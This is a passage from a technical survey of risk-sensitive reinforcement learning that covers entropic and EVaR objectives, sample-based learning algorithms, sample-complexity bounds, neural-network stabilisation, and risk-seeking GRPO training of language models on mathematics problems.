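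The theorem covers only recursions that succeed in every process. A recursion with another objective may find the best policy in a particular process, but it is not guaranteed to. Marthe and colleagues note that deep-learning programs often choose actions by a CVaR-like score of a learned distribution, and that this sometimes improves the mean return, possibly because it changes how the agent explores.

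### Evaluating is easier than optimising

To evaluate a fixed policy, a program can carry several statistics backward together. The second moment of the return, for a known reward r, satisfies

E[(r + G)²] = r² + 2r E[G] + E[G²],

so it cannot be computed from the next second moment alone, but the mean and the second moment together are enough. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call a finite set of statistics Bellman closed if the rewards and the same statistics at the next states always determine it. For statistics of the form E[h(G)] in discounted processes, they prove that the only closed sets are those equivalent to the moments up to some order.

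Without discounting, exponentials join the list. The closed sets consist of the statistics E[Gˡ exp(λG)] for l = 0, 1, …, L, or combinations of them. Marthe and colleagues credit Rowland and colleagues with showing that no other form is possible, and they prove that these sets are closed. For L = 1 and λ = β, the extra recursion is

E[(r + G) exp(β(r + G))] = exp(βr) ( r E[exp(βG)] + E[G exp(βG)] ).

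Dividing E[G exp(βG)] by E[exp(βG)] gives the mean return under the imaginary opponent's probabilities. For the gamble between 2 and −0.5 at β = −1, this mean is −0.310, and adding the opponent's penalty of 0.424 gives the certainty equivalent, 0.114. A program that stores one more number per state can therefore report how much of a policy's value comes from the penalty.

The mean and the second moment give the variance of any fixed policy. Optimising is harder because the recursion selects one action in each state before the combination of statistics needed at earlier states is known. An agent that maximises mean minus variance state by state can choose the worse plan, as in the earlier example where it took 10 instead of 2.

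Some objectives are hard even to evaluate. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that no closed set of statistics can contain a quantile, though the maximum and minimum can belong to one. Marthe and colleagues know of no closed set that gives CVaR. A program can instead approximate each return distribution by N equally weighted points. For T steps and rewards that span a range Δ, Marthe and colleagues bound the error in Wasserstein distance by T²Δ/(2N) and the error in CVaR at level α by T²Δ/(2αN).

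They tested this on a chain of 70 steps, each paying 0 or 1 with equal probability, with N = 1,000. The error bound is 2.45 for the return distribution and 24.5 for CVaR, here the mean of the worst tenth of returns. The measured error in CVaR grew with the square of the horizon, as the bound does, but was several times smaller than the bound. For exponential utilities, the factor that multiplies the distribution's error bound grows exponentially with the range of the return, so the exact recursion is better.

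### Adding state or discounting

Both theorems concern recursions on the original states. If the state also records the running total of rewards, the agent can make a separate decision for each total, so the translation property is no longer necessary, although independence still is. This is why every expected utility can be optimised on the enlarged state, as *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) confirms for undiscounted problems with a finite horizon. The paper also gives other objectives that the method can optimise over a finite horizon. It is an open question whether the method can optimise any objective other than an expected utility in the infinite discounted case.

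CVaR lacks the independence property, so optimizing it requires both the running total and the search over starting budgets described earlier. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) instead adds the CVaR level to the state. Hau and colleagues point to counterexamples in which this method overestimates the best value and returns a suboptimal policy.

Discounting has the opposite effect, because it makes the translation property stricter. The recursion now evaluates r + γG, so the ranking must stay the same under multiplication by γ as well as under a shift. An exponential utility with a fixed β doesn't meet this condition. For example, the agent with β = −1 refuses the doubled gamble of 4 or −1 but accepts it at half stakes. The mean is the only continuous objective that meets the condition, and an entropic agent has to let β shrink with time.

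Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures*, show where the shrinking parameter fits. They study valuations defined by backward stochastic differential equations, the continuous-time counterpart of a backward recursion. With the rule for constants, they recover the entropic family. Without it, and under an additional assumption, the law-invariant valuations of a payment X at time T have the form

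ρₜ[X] = Φ⁻¹(t, E[Φ(T, X) | information at t]),

where Φ may change with time. Setting Φ(t, x) = exp(βe^(−rt)x) for an interest rate r gives the discounted static objective, with a parameter βe^(−rt) that shrinks over time. The rule for constants fails here for an ordinary reason. A sure payment of 1 at a later date is worth less than 1 today.

### Entropic value at risk

EVaR has no Bellman equation of its own, but a planner can optimise it by solving entropic problems. Because EVaR is a supremum over β, finding the best policy involves two maximisations, one over policies and one over β, and their order does not matter:

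max over policies of EVaR_α[G] = sup over β < 0 of { V⋆(β) − log(1/α)/|β| }.

Here V⋆(β) is the best entropic value from the start. Backward recursion computes it, using the shrinking parameter if there is discounting. The exchange would not generally be valid if EVaR were a minimum over β.

Hau and colleagues conclude that, when some β attains the supremum, an EVaR-optimal policy is also optimal for the entropic objective at that β. An optimal policy can therefore be deterministic and depend only on the state and the time. EVaR is still not time-consistent. In the two-step tree at α = 0.96, a mild degree of risk aversion, the gambling plan has an EVaR of 1.051 at the start and the safe plan 1.037. If the agent reaches state d and applies EVaR again from there, the gamble is worth 0.395 and the safe option 0.5, so it switches to the safe option. To carry out the gambling plan, it has to keep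 using the entropic objective with the β that was optimal at the start, about −0.24.

The function of β in braces can have several peaks, so Hau and colleagues search a grid. They begin at |β| = 8δ/Δ², where δ is the tolerated error and Δ is the range of the return. Each further grid point reduces the penalty log(1/α)/|β| by exactly δ, until the penalty is at most δ. V⋆(β) never increases as |β| grows, so a value of β between two neighbouring grid points can improve on the one with the smaller |β| by at most δ. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the error for values of |β| below the grid, and the small remaining penalty bounds it for those above.

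The number of entropic problems is about Δ² log(1/α)/(8δ²), which for Δ = 10 and α = 0.1 is 29 when δ = 1 and about 2,900 when δ = 0.1. Marthe and colleagues reduce this work with the optimality front, since neighbouring values of β usually share a policy.

Hau and colleagues also scored the policies from their five test problems by CVaR, the mean of the worst tenth of returns. The EVaR-based method does not optimise CVaR directly.

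| Problem | EVaR through entropic problems | CVaR applied at every step | CVaR with the risk level in the state | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | −4.62 | −10.00 | −4.83 | −4.56 |
| Gambler | 7.87 | 0.00 | 8.27 | 5.47 |
| Stock 1 | 76.6 | 0.0 | 55.1 | 52.3 |
| Stock 2 | 195 | 135 | 82 | 193 |
| River | 382 | 217 | 101 | 379 |

Applying CVaR at every step did worse than ignoring risk on all five problems, even though the results were scored by CVaR. The method that adds the risk level to the state did best only on the gambler problem. Hau and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because it tends to return suboptimal policies. The method took between 15 seconds and 13 minutes, while the one based on EVaR took less than 7 seconds on every problem.

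## Learning the values from samples

Every method so far uses the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which a learner usually does not know. It instead observes one transition at a time, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An expected-value agent can learn from these transitions using Q-learning, the standard way to learn action values without a model. After moving from s to s′ and receiving reward r, the agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a small step towards the target r + V(s′), where V(s′) is the highest action value in s′. A single target may be far off, but its average over next states is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so the errors cancel over many visits.

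In the entropic equation the average sits inside a logarithm. With only one next state there is nothing to average, and the logarithm cancels the exponential:

r + (1/β) log exp(βV(s′)) = r + V(s′).

The risk parameter β does not appear in this target, so a program that uses it is ordinary Q-learning for any β. At the root of the two-step tree, with the safe option in d, the next states are worth 2 and 0.5. At β = −1, the program learns a value of 1.25 for the root, but the correct value is 0.992.

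A learner with a simulator can draw several next states for the same state and action and take the logarithm of the average of their exponentiated values. This reduces the bias but does not remove it. At the root, the estimate averages 1.121 with two draws and 1.013 with ten. The bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of draws. Jonnalagadda and colleagues note that the bias is optimistic when β is negative, so a risk-averse learner underestimates its risks.

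### Averaging in exponential units

The simplest remedy is to learn x(s, a) = exp(βQ(s, a)) and take the logarithm only at the end. In the exponential form the average over next states is the outermost operation, so one transition gives an unbiased target. For negative β and no discounting, the update with step size α is

x(s, a) ← x(s, a) + α [ exp(βr) · min over a′ of x(s′, a′) − x(s, a) ].

At the root of the tree the targets are 0.135 and 0.607, which average to 0.371, and −log(0.371) is 0.992.

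Vivek Borkar published a Q-learning algorithm for the long-run entropic average in 2002. For problems with a fixed number of steps, Fei and colleagues average exp(β[r + V(s′)]) over all past visits to each state-action pair at each step.

Thoppe and colleagues carry the idea over to the discounted equation with a fixed β, for risk-averse agents. They put the discount factor inside the risk measure, which leaves a plain average over next states, and their update is

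x(s, a) ← x(s, a) + α [ exp(βr) · (min over a′ of x(s′, a′))^γ − x(s, a) ].

Updating x by multiplication instead of addition, so that the new x is x^(1−α) times the target to the power α, loses the risk sensitivity. Taking logarithms turns this update into Q ← (1 − α)Q + α(r + γV(s′)), which is ordinary Q-learning.

The additive update converges with probability 1 if the learner keeps visiting every state and action and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The usual contraction proof does not apply, because the equation contracts ratios of x while the update adds differences. Thoppe and colleagues instead bound x above and below by multiples of its correct value. Suppose every entry of x is at least m times its correct value, with m below 1. The average target is at least m^γ times the correct value, because the next-state entries enter with the power γ. Since m^γ is larger than m,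 the lower multiple rises towards 1. The same argument shows that the upper multiple falls towards 1.

### A second running average

Thoppe and colleagues also give an algorithm that stays closer to Q-learning. It keeps the values in ordinary units and estimates the inner average separately, in a second table g. With the discount factor outside the risk measure, each transition triggers two updates:

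g(s, a) ← g(s, a) + α₁ [ exp(βr/γ + βV(s′)) − g(s, a) ],

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α₂ [ (γ/β) log g(s, a) − Q(s, a) ].

The step size α₂ must shrink faster than α₁. Q then changes much more slowly than g, so g can settle near the correct average for the current Q. The second update can safely take the logarithm of g, because g already averages over many transitions.

The first algorithm takes less computation and has one step size to tune. The second, as published, updates the whole Q table at every step, although updating a single entry would also work. Its advantage is that the Bellman operator in ordinary units shrinks the largest error by the factor γ, as in the risk-neutral case. Thoppe and colleagues expect this to make the second algorithm easier to combine with neural networks and other approximations.

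For independent samples, they prove that the error of the two-table method after n steps falls at a rate that can be arbitrarily close to 1/√n. For the one-table method, they prove that rate only when the table is a single number. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to whole tables, and to data from a single continuing run, for both methods. The rates leave out constant factors, which can be very large. In the rare-disaster example, where β = −0.1 and a bad state costs 10 per step, the convergence proof allows entries of x anywhere between 1/67,000 and 67,000.

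### Replacing the logarithm by a bound

A third remedy replaces the logarithm with the lower bound that the relative-entropy formula gives, E_q[W(S′)] − KL(q ‖ p), where q is a learned model of the transitions and W = βU is the scaled value under the fixed-β equation. After each transition, the program of Jonnalagadda and colleagues

1. forms the target βr + γ[W(s′) + log q(s′ | s)],
2. moves W(s) towards it, and
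3. adjusts q to make the observed s′ more likely.

The term log q stands in for the divergence, which the program cannot compute without knowing p. The method uses no exponentials, so it avoids the overflow they can cause. With values that are linear in fixed features and enough regularisation, the mean squared error of the parameters provably falls like 1/t.

However, q approaches the true probabilities p instead of the reweighted ones, so the parameters converge to the wrong values. At the root of the tree, the correct scaled value at β = −1 is −0.992. With q = p, the bound gives −1.25, the risk-neutral answer. The log q term then subtracts another log 2, for a total of −1.943. Dividing by β gives a certainty equivalent of 1.943 for a fair chance of 2 or 0.5, so a critic meant to be risk-averse values the gamble almost at its best outcome. At β = −0.01, which the paper uses on several tasks,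 one fair coin flip would add about 69 to the value before discounting. Jonnalagadda and colleagues bound the resulting error in the scaled value by γ/(1 − γ) times the maximum over states of the scaled Jensen gap plus the entropy of the next state.

Their experiments do not settle whether this matters in practice. On a grid with a cliff, the agent with β = −0.01 took a longer route on average (17.0 steps) than the agent with β = 0.01 (15.0 steps). But transitions on that grid are deterministic, so the only risk came from the policy's randomness. On share portfolios from 2021 to 2023, the version with β = −0.01, a value chosen on 2020 data, returned 22 per cent. A method that learns the whole return distribution returned 47 per cent with a smaller maximum loss.

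### Why rare events dominate

Averaging in exponential units removes the bias but can leave a very large variance. In the rare-disaster example, the risky action leads to disaster with probability 0.01. At β = −0.1, a disaster enters the average as exp(10), about 22,000, and every other outcome enters as 1. After 50 tries there is a 61 per cent chance the learner has seen no disaster. A learner that has seen none, and knows the values of the next states, values the action at 1, when the correct value is −47.59.

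Lower bounds show that no algorithm can avoid this. Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, construct processes with two final states. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step forever, so its value is L = 1/(1 − γ), and the bad state gives no reward. Every action outside these states gives no immediate reward and leads to one of them. The learner has to find out how likely each action is to lead to the bad state.

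For a risk-averse agent, let an action fail with probability f. The average of exp(β × value) over the two final states is

f + (1 − f) exp(−|β|L).

The second term is tiny, so a failure probability of about exp(−|β|L) is enough to double the sum. With γ = 0.9 and β = −1, L is 10 and exp(−10) is one in 22,026. An action that never fails gives a certainty equivalent of 10. An action that fails once in 22,026 tries gives 9.31, and one that fails twice as often gives 8.90. The expected values of the three actions differ by less than 0.001.

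To tell these actions apart, the learner has to see failures, which occur about once in every 22,026 tries. To estimate the value to within ε, it needs the failure probability to within a relative error of order |β|ε, which takes about 1/(βε)² failures. The number of tries for each state and action is therefore of order exp(|β|L)/(β²ε²). For a risk-seeking agent, the construction instead makes success rare, with probability about exp(−βL), and a learner that has never seen a success cannot determine the action's value.

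The number of samples needed includes a factor of exp(|β|R), where R is the range of the return, so the designer's choice of β determines this factor. The rule β = −3/d keeps the chance of a shortfall of d below 5 per cent. It gives a factor of exp(3), about 20, when d equals R, and exp(9), about 8,100, when d is a third of R.

### Regret in episodes

The first guarantees of this kind concern a learner that plays K episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, and has no simulator. Its regret is the sum over episodes of the gap between the best certainty equivalent and that of the policy it used. Up to logarithmic factors, the upper bounds for S states and A actions are:

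- Fei and others in 2020: exp(|β|H²) · (exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β| · H√(S²AK),
- Fei and colleagues in 2021: (exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β| · H√(S²AK).

At |β| = 0.5 and H = 10, the factor removed in 2021 is exp(50), about 5 × 10²¹. It came from the analysis and from an exploration bonus that was too large. The older proof bounded the growth of errors in V by a factor of exp(|β|H) per step, or exp(|β|H²) over H steps. The newer proof bounds errors in exp(βV) instead. For positive β, each step multiplies these errors by only exp(βr), and the product over an episode is at most exp(βH).

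The algorithm explores by optimism, adding a bonus to the estimated average for actions it has rarely tried. If β is negative, it subtracts the bonus, because lower averages are then better. In the 2021 version, the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. It also shrinks as the episode nears its end, because exp(βV) can vary less when fewer steps remain.

Liang and Luo obtain the same bound by learning return distributions. They also find errors in the proof of the 2020 lower bound. In their version, for positive β, every algorithm has regret of at least order (exp(βH/6) − 1)/β · √(SAHK) on some process. This becomes the known risk-neutral bound as β goes to 0. In the example above, the exponential is 2.3 in the lower bound and 148 in the upper bound, so a wide gap remains.

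The exponent is better understood when the goal is to find one good policy and then stop. Converting the best regret bounds directly gives an episode count that grows like exp(2|β|H), because the number of episodes needed to reach a given average regret grows with the square of the factor in the regret bound. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* replaces this with exp(|β|G), where G is the largest total reward possible in one episode, and proves a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors for small errors. Since G is at most H and may be much smaller, a long process with sparse rewards can need far fewer episodes than a bound based on H suggests.

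### The price of the fixed-β discounted equation

Mortensen and Talebi study the discounted equation with a fixed β, for a learner with a simulator. Their algorithm tries every action in every state equally often, estimates the transition probabilities from the counts, and runs value iteration on the estimated model. It finds all optimal action values to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the total number of samples is at least

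2SAγ² / (ε²(1 − γ)²) · ((exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) − 1)/|β|)² · log(2SA/δ).

The theorem is stated with log(SA/δ), but the proof needs the factor of 2. The square doubles the exponent relative to their lower bound, which comes from the construction with two final states. In October 2026 Bahrami and colleagues removed the extra exponential with a finer analysis of the same algorithm. The table omits logarithmic factors, and E stands for exp(|β|/(1 − γ)). The upper bounds hold for small ε.

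| What the learner has, and wants | Samples that suffice | Samples that some process requires |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, action values (2025) | SA E² / (ε²(1 − γ)²β²) | SA E / (ε²β²) |
| Simulator, action values (2026) | SA E / (ε²(1 − γ)²β²) | SA E / (ε²β²) |
| Simulator, a policy (2026) | SA E · min{S, 1/(1 − γ)²} / (ε²(1 − γ)²β²) | SA E / (ε²β²) |
| Fixed data, a policy (2026) | SC (E + 1/E − 2) / (d ε²(1 − γ)²β²) | SC (E + 1/E − 2) / (ε²(1 − γ)β²) |

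The last row is for a learner that cannot experiment and has only a fixed set of past transitions. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, lower the estimated reward of poorly covered actions before running value iteration, so the policy avoids actions that look good only for lack of data. In the bounds, C measures how badly the data cover the best policy. It is the largest ratio, over state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits the pair (capped at 1/S) to how often the pair appears in the data. The smallest share of time the best policy spends in any state is d, and the upper bound is much worse when d is small.

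The expression E + 1/E − 2 is the same for β and −β. Its ratio to β² tends to 1/(1 − γ)² as β goes to 0, so the lower bound for fixed data becomes the known risk-neutral bound, SC/(ε²(1 − γ)³). The lower bounds for the simulator do not recover the risk-neutral case in this way, because they give no information when |β| is below (1 − γ) log 3.

These bounds all describe the worst case. Mortensen and Talebi tested their algorithm on a chain of eight states, where swimming against the current to the far end earns a reward of 1 per step and staying at the near end earns 0.05. They set γ = 0.95, used between 160 and 1,600 samples, and averaged over 1,000 runs. Reaching a given accuracy took more samples at β = −1 than for a risk-neutral agent, and many more at β = −1.25. The worst-case factor E at β = −1 is exp(20), about 485 million, so this chain is evidently not a hard case. Still, the sharp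 rise between −1 and −1.25 shows the kind of sensitivity to β that the bounds describe.

### A test with neural networks

A table can't hold a separate value for every state of a robot or other system with continuous states. Neural networks can approximate the values instead, but they add a numerical problem. In CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, each step gives a reward of 1. At β = 1, the exponential of the total reward over 200 steps is exp(200), or about 10⁸⁷, but single-precision numbers only go up to about 10³⁸. At β = −1, the exponential rounds to zero.

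Granados and Pacheco trained networks to output x directly at β = −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1, for 200,000 steps each. With negative β the outputs and gradients were almost zero, and with positive β they were orders of magnitude too large. Only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy.

The repair lets the network output z = βQ and uses exponentials only in the training loss, (exp(z) − exp(y))², where the target is y = βr + γz′ and z′ is the output for the next state. The loss is smallest when exp(z) equals the average of exp(y), so the learner still averages in exponential units. The gradient contains the factor exp(z)(exp(z) − exp(y)). The program factors out the larger of exp(z) and exp(y), leaving a remainder between −1 and 1, then rescales the large part across the batch and clips it. With this change, the learner found optimal policies in all four settings. CartPole is deterministic,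 so the test shows numerical stability but does not measure how the method handles risk.

The tests of risk used simulated robots. In three of the tests, a swimmer, a running "half-cheetah" or a four-legged "ant" earned reward for speed in either direction. Beyond a certain position, each step also added a random reward with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 (7 for the ant), which gives a risk-neutral agent no reason to avoid that region. Over ten random seeds, agents trained with the new method spent little time there. They earned about as much as agents trained with a leading mean-variance method and did better on the ant. The new method also beat an earlier entropic method on every task. On an inverted pendulum with noise of standard deviation 1, the agent sought out the noisy region at β = 1 and avoided it at β = −1.

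These results confirm the direction of the agents' preferences more than their size. When β is negative, Gaussian noise lowers an entropic agent's value by |β|σ²/2 per step. On the pendulum at β = −1 this is 0.5, which ordinary draws are enough to estimate. With a standard deviation of 10, the reduction at β = −1 would be 50 per step, and estimating it would require draws near −100, ten standard deviations below the mean. No training run contains such a draw, so a learner can find out that the region is bad but not how bad it is under the entropic criterion. Clipping probably adds to this problem because it limits the largest exponentials, which come from the worst runs when β is negative. Granados and Pacheco say that their stabilisers may not suffice in every setting and that β needs tuning for each task.

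### Risk-seeking training of language models

Positive β has been used to train language models to solve mathematics problems. In the usual method, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, a checker scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that this mostly reinforces what a model already tends to do, so it is right more often on a single attempt, but its answers become so alike that extra attempts help less.

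They replace the mean score for each problem by its entropic certainty equivalent with β > 0. A whole answer counts as one action with one reward, so there is no Bellman recursion to solve, only the estimation problem. The weight of an answer with score R in the update changes from R minus the group average to

(1/β) ( exp(βR) / (group average of exp(βR)) − 1 ).

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to each problem, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. In the usual method, the total weight of the answers, ignoring signs, is 1.875 whether one answer is correct or 15 are. At β = 2, the total is 4.28 with one correct answer and 0.86 with 15, so the harder problem has about five times the influence.

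In a toy experiment with 100 actions and fixed rewards, the best action has a reward of 1.0, a second peak has a reward of 0.6, and the policy starts out concentrated on the second peak. Training stayed at 0.6 when the risk parameter β was below 4 and reached 1.0 when β was 4 or more. Since the rewards are not random, the best policy is the same at every β. The parameter affects only how the policy learns, and very large values slow learning down.

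Jiang and colleagues then trained five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of competition and textbook problems, with up to 1,024 answers per problem. Compared with GRPO, the new weights raised the chance that at least one of several answers was right, and the accuracy of single answers stayed the same or improved. Five of the six sets have only 30 or 40 problems, so small differences between methods on those sets are weak evidence.

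The exponential factor is mild here because the scores span only 1, which makes it exp(β) instead of exp(βH). Rare events still cause difficulty, but in another form. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains no correct one 98 per cent of the time. All the weights in such a group are zero at any β, and the training procedure discards it.
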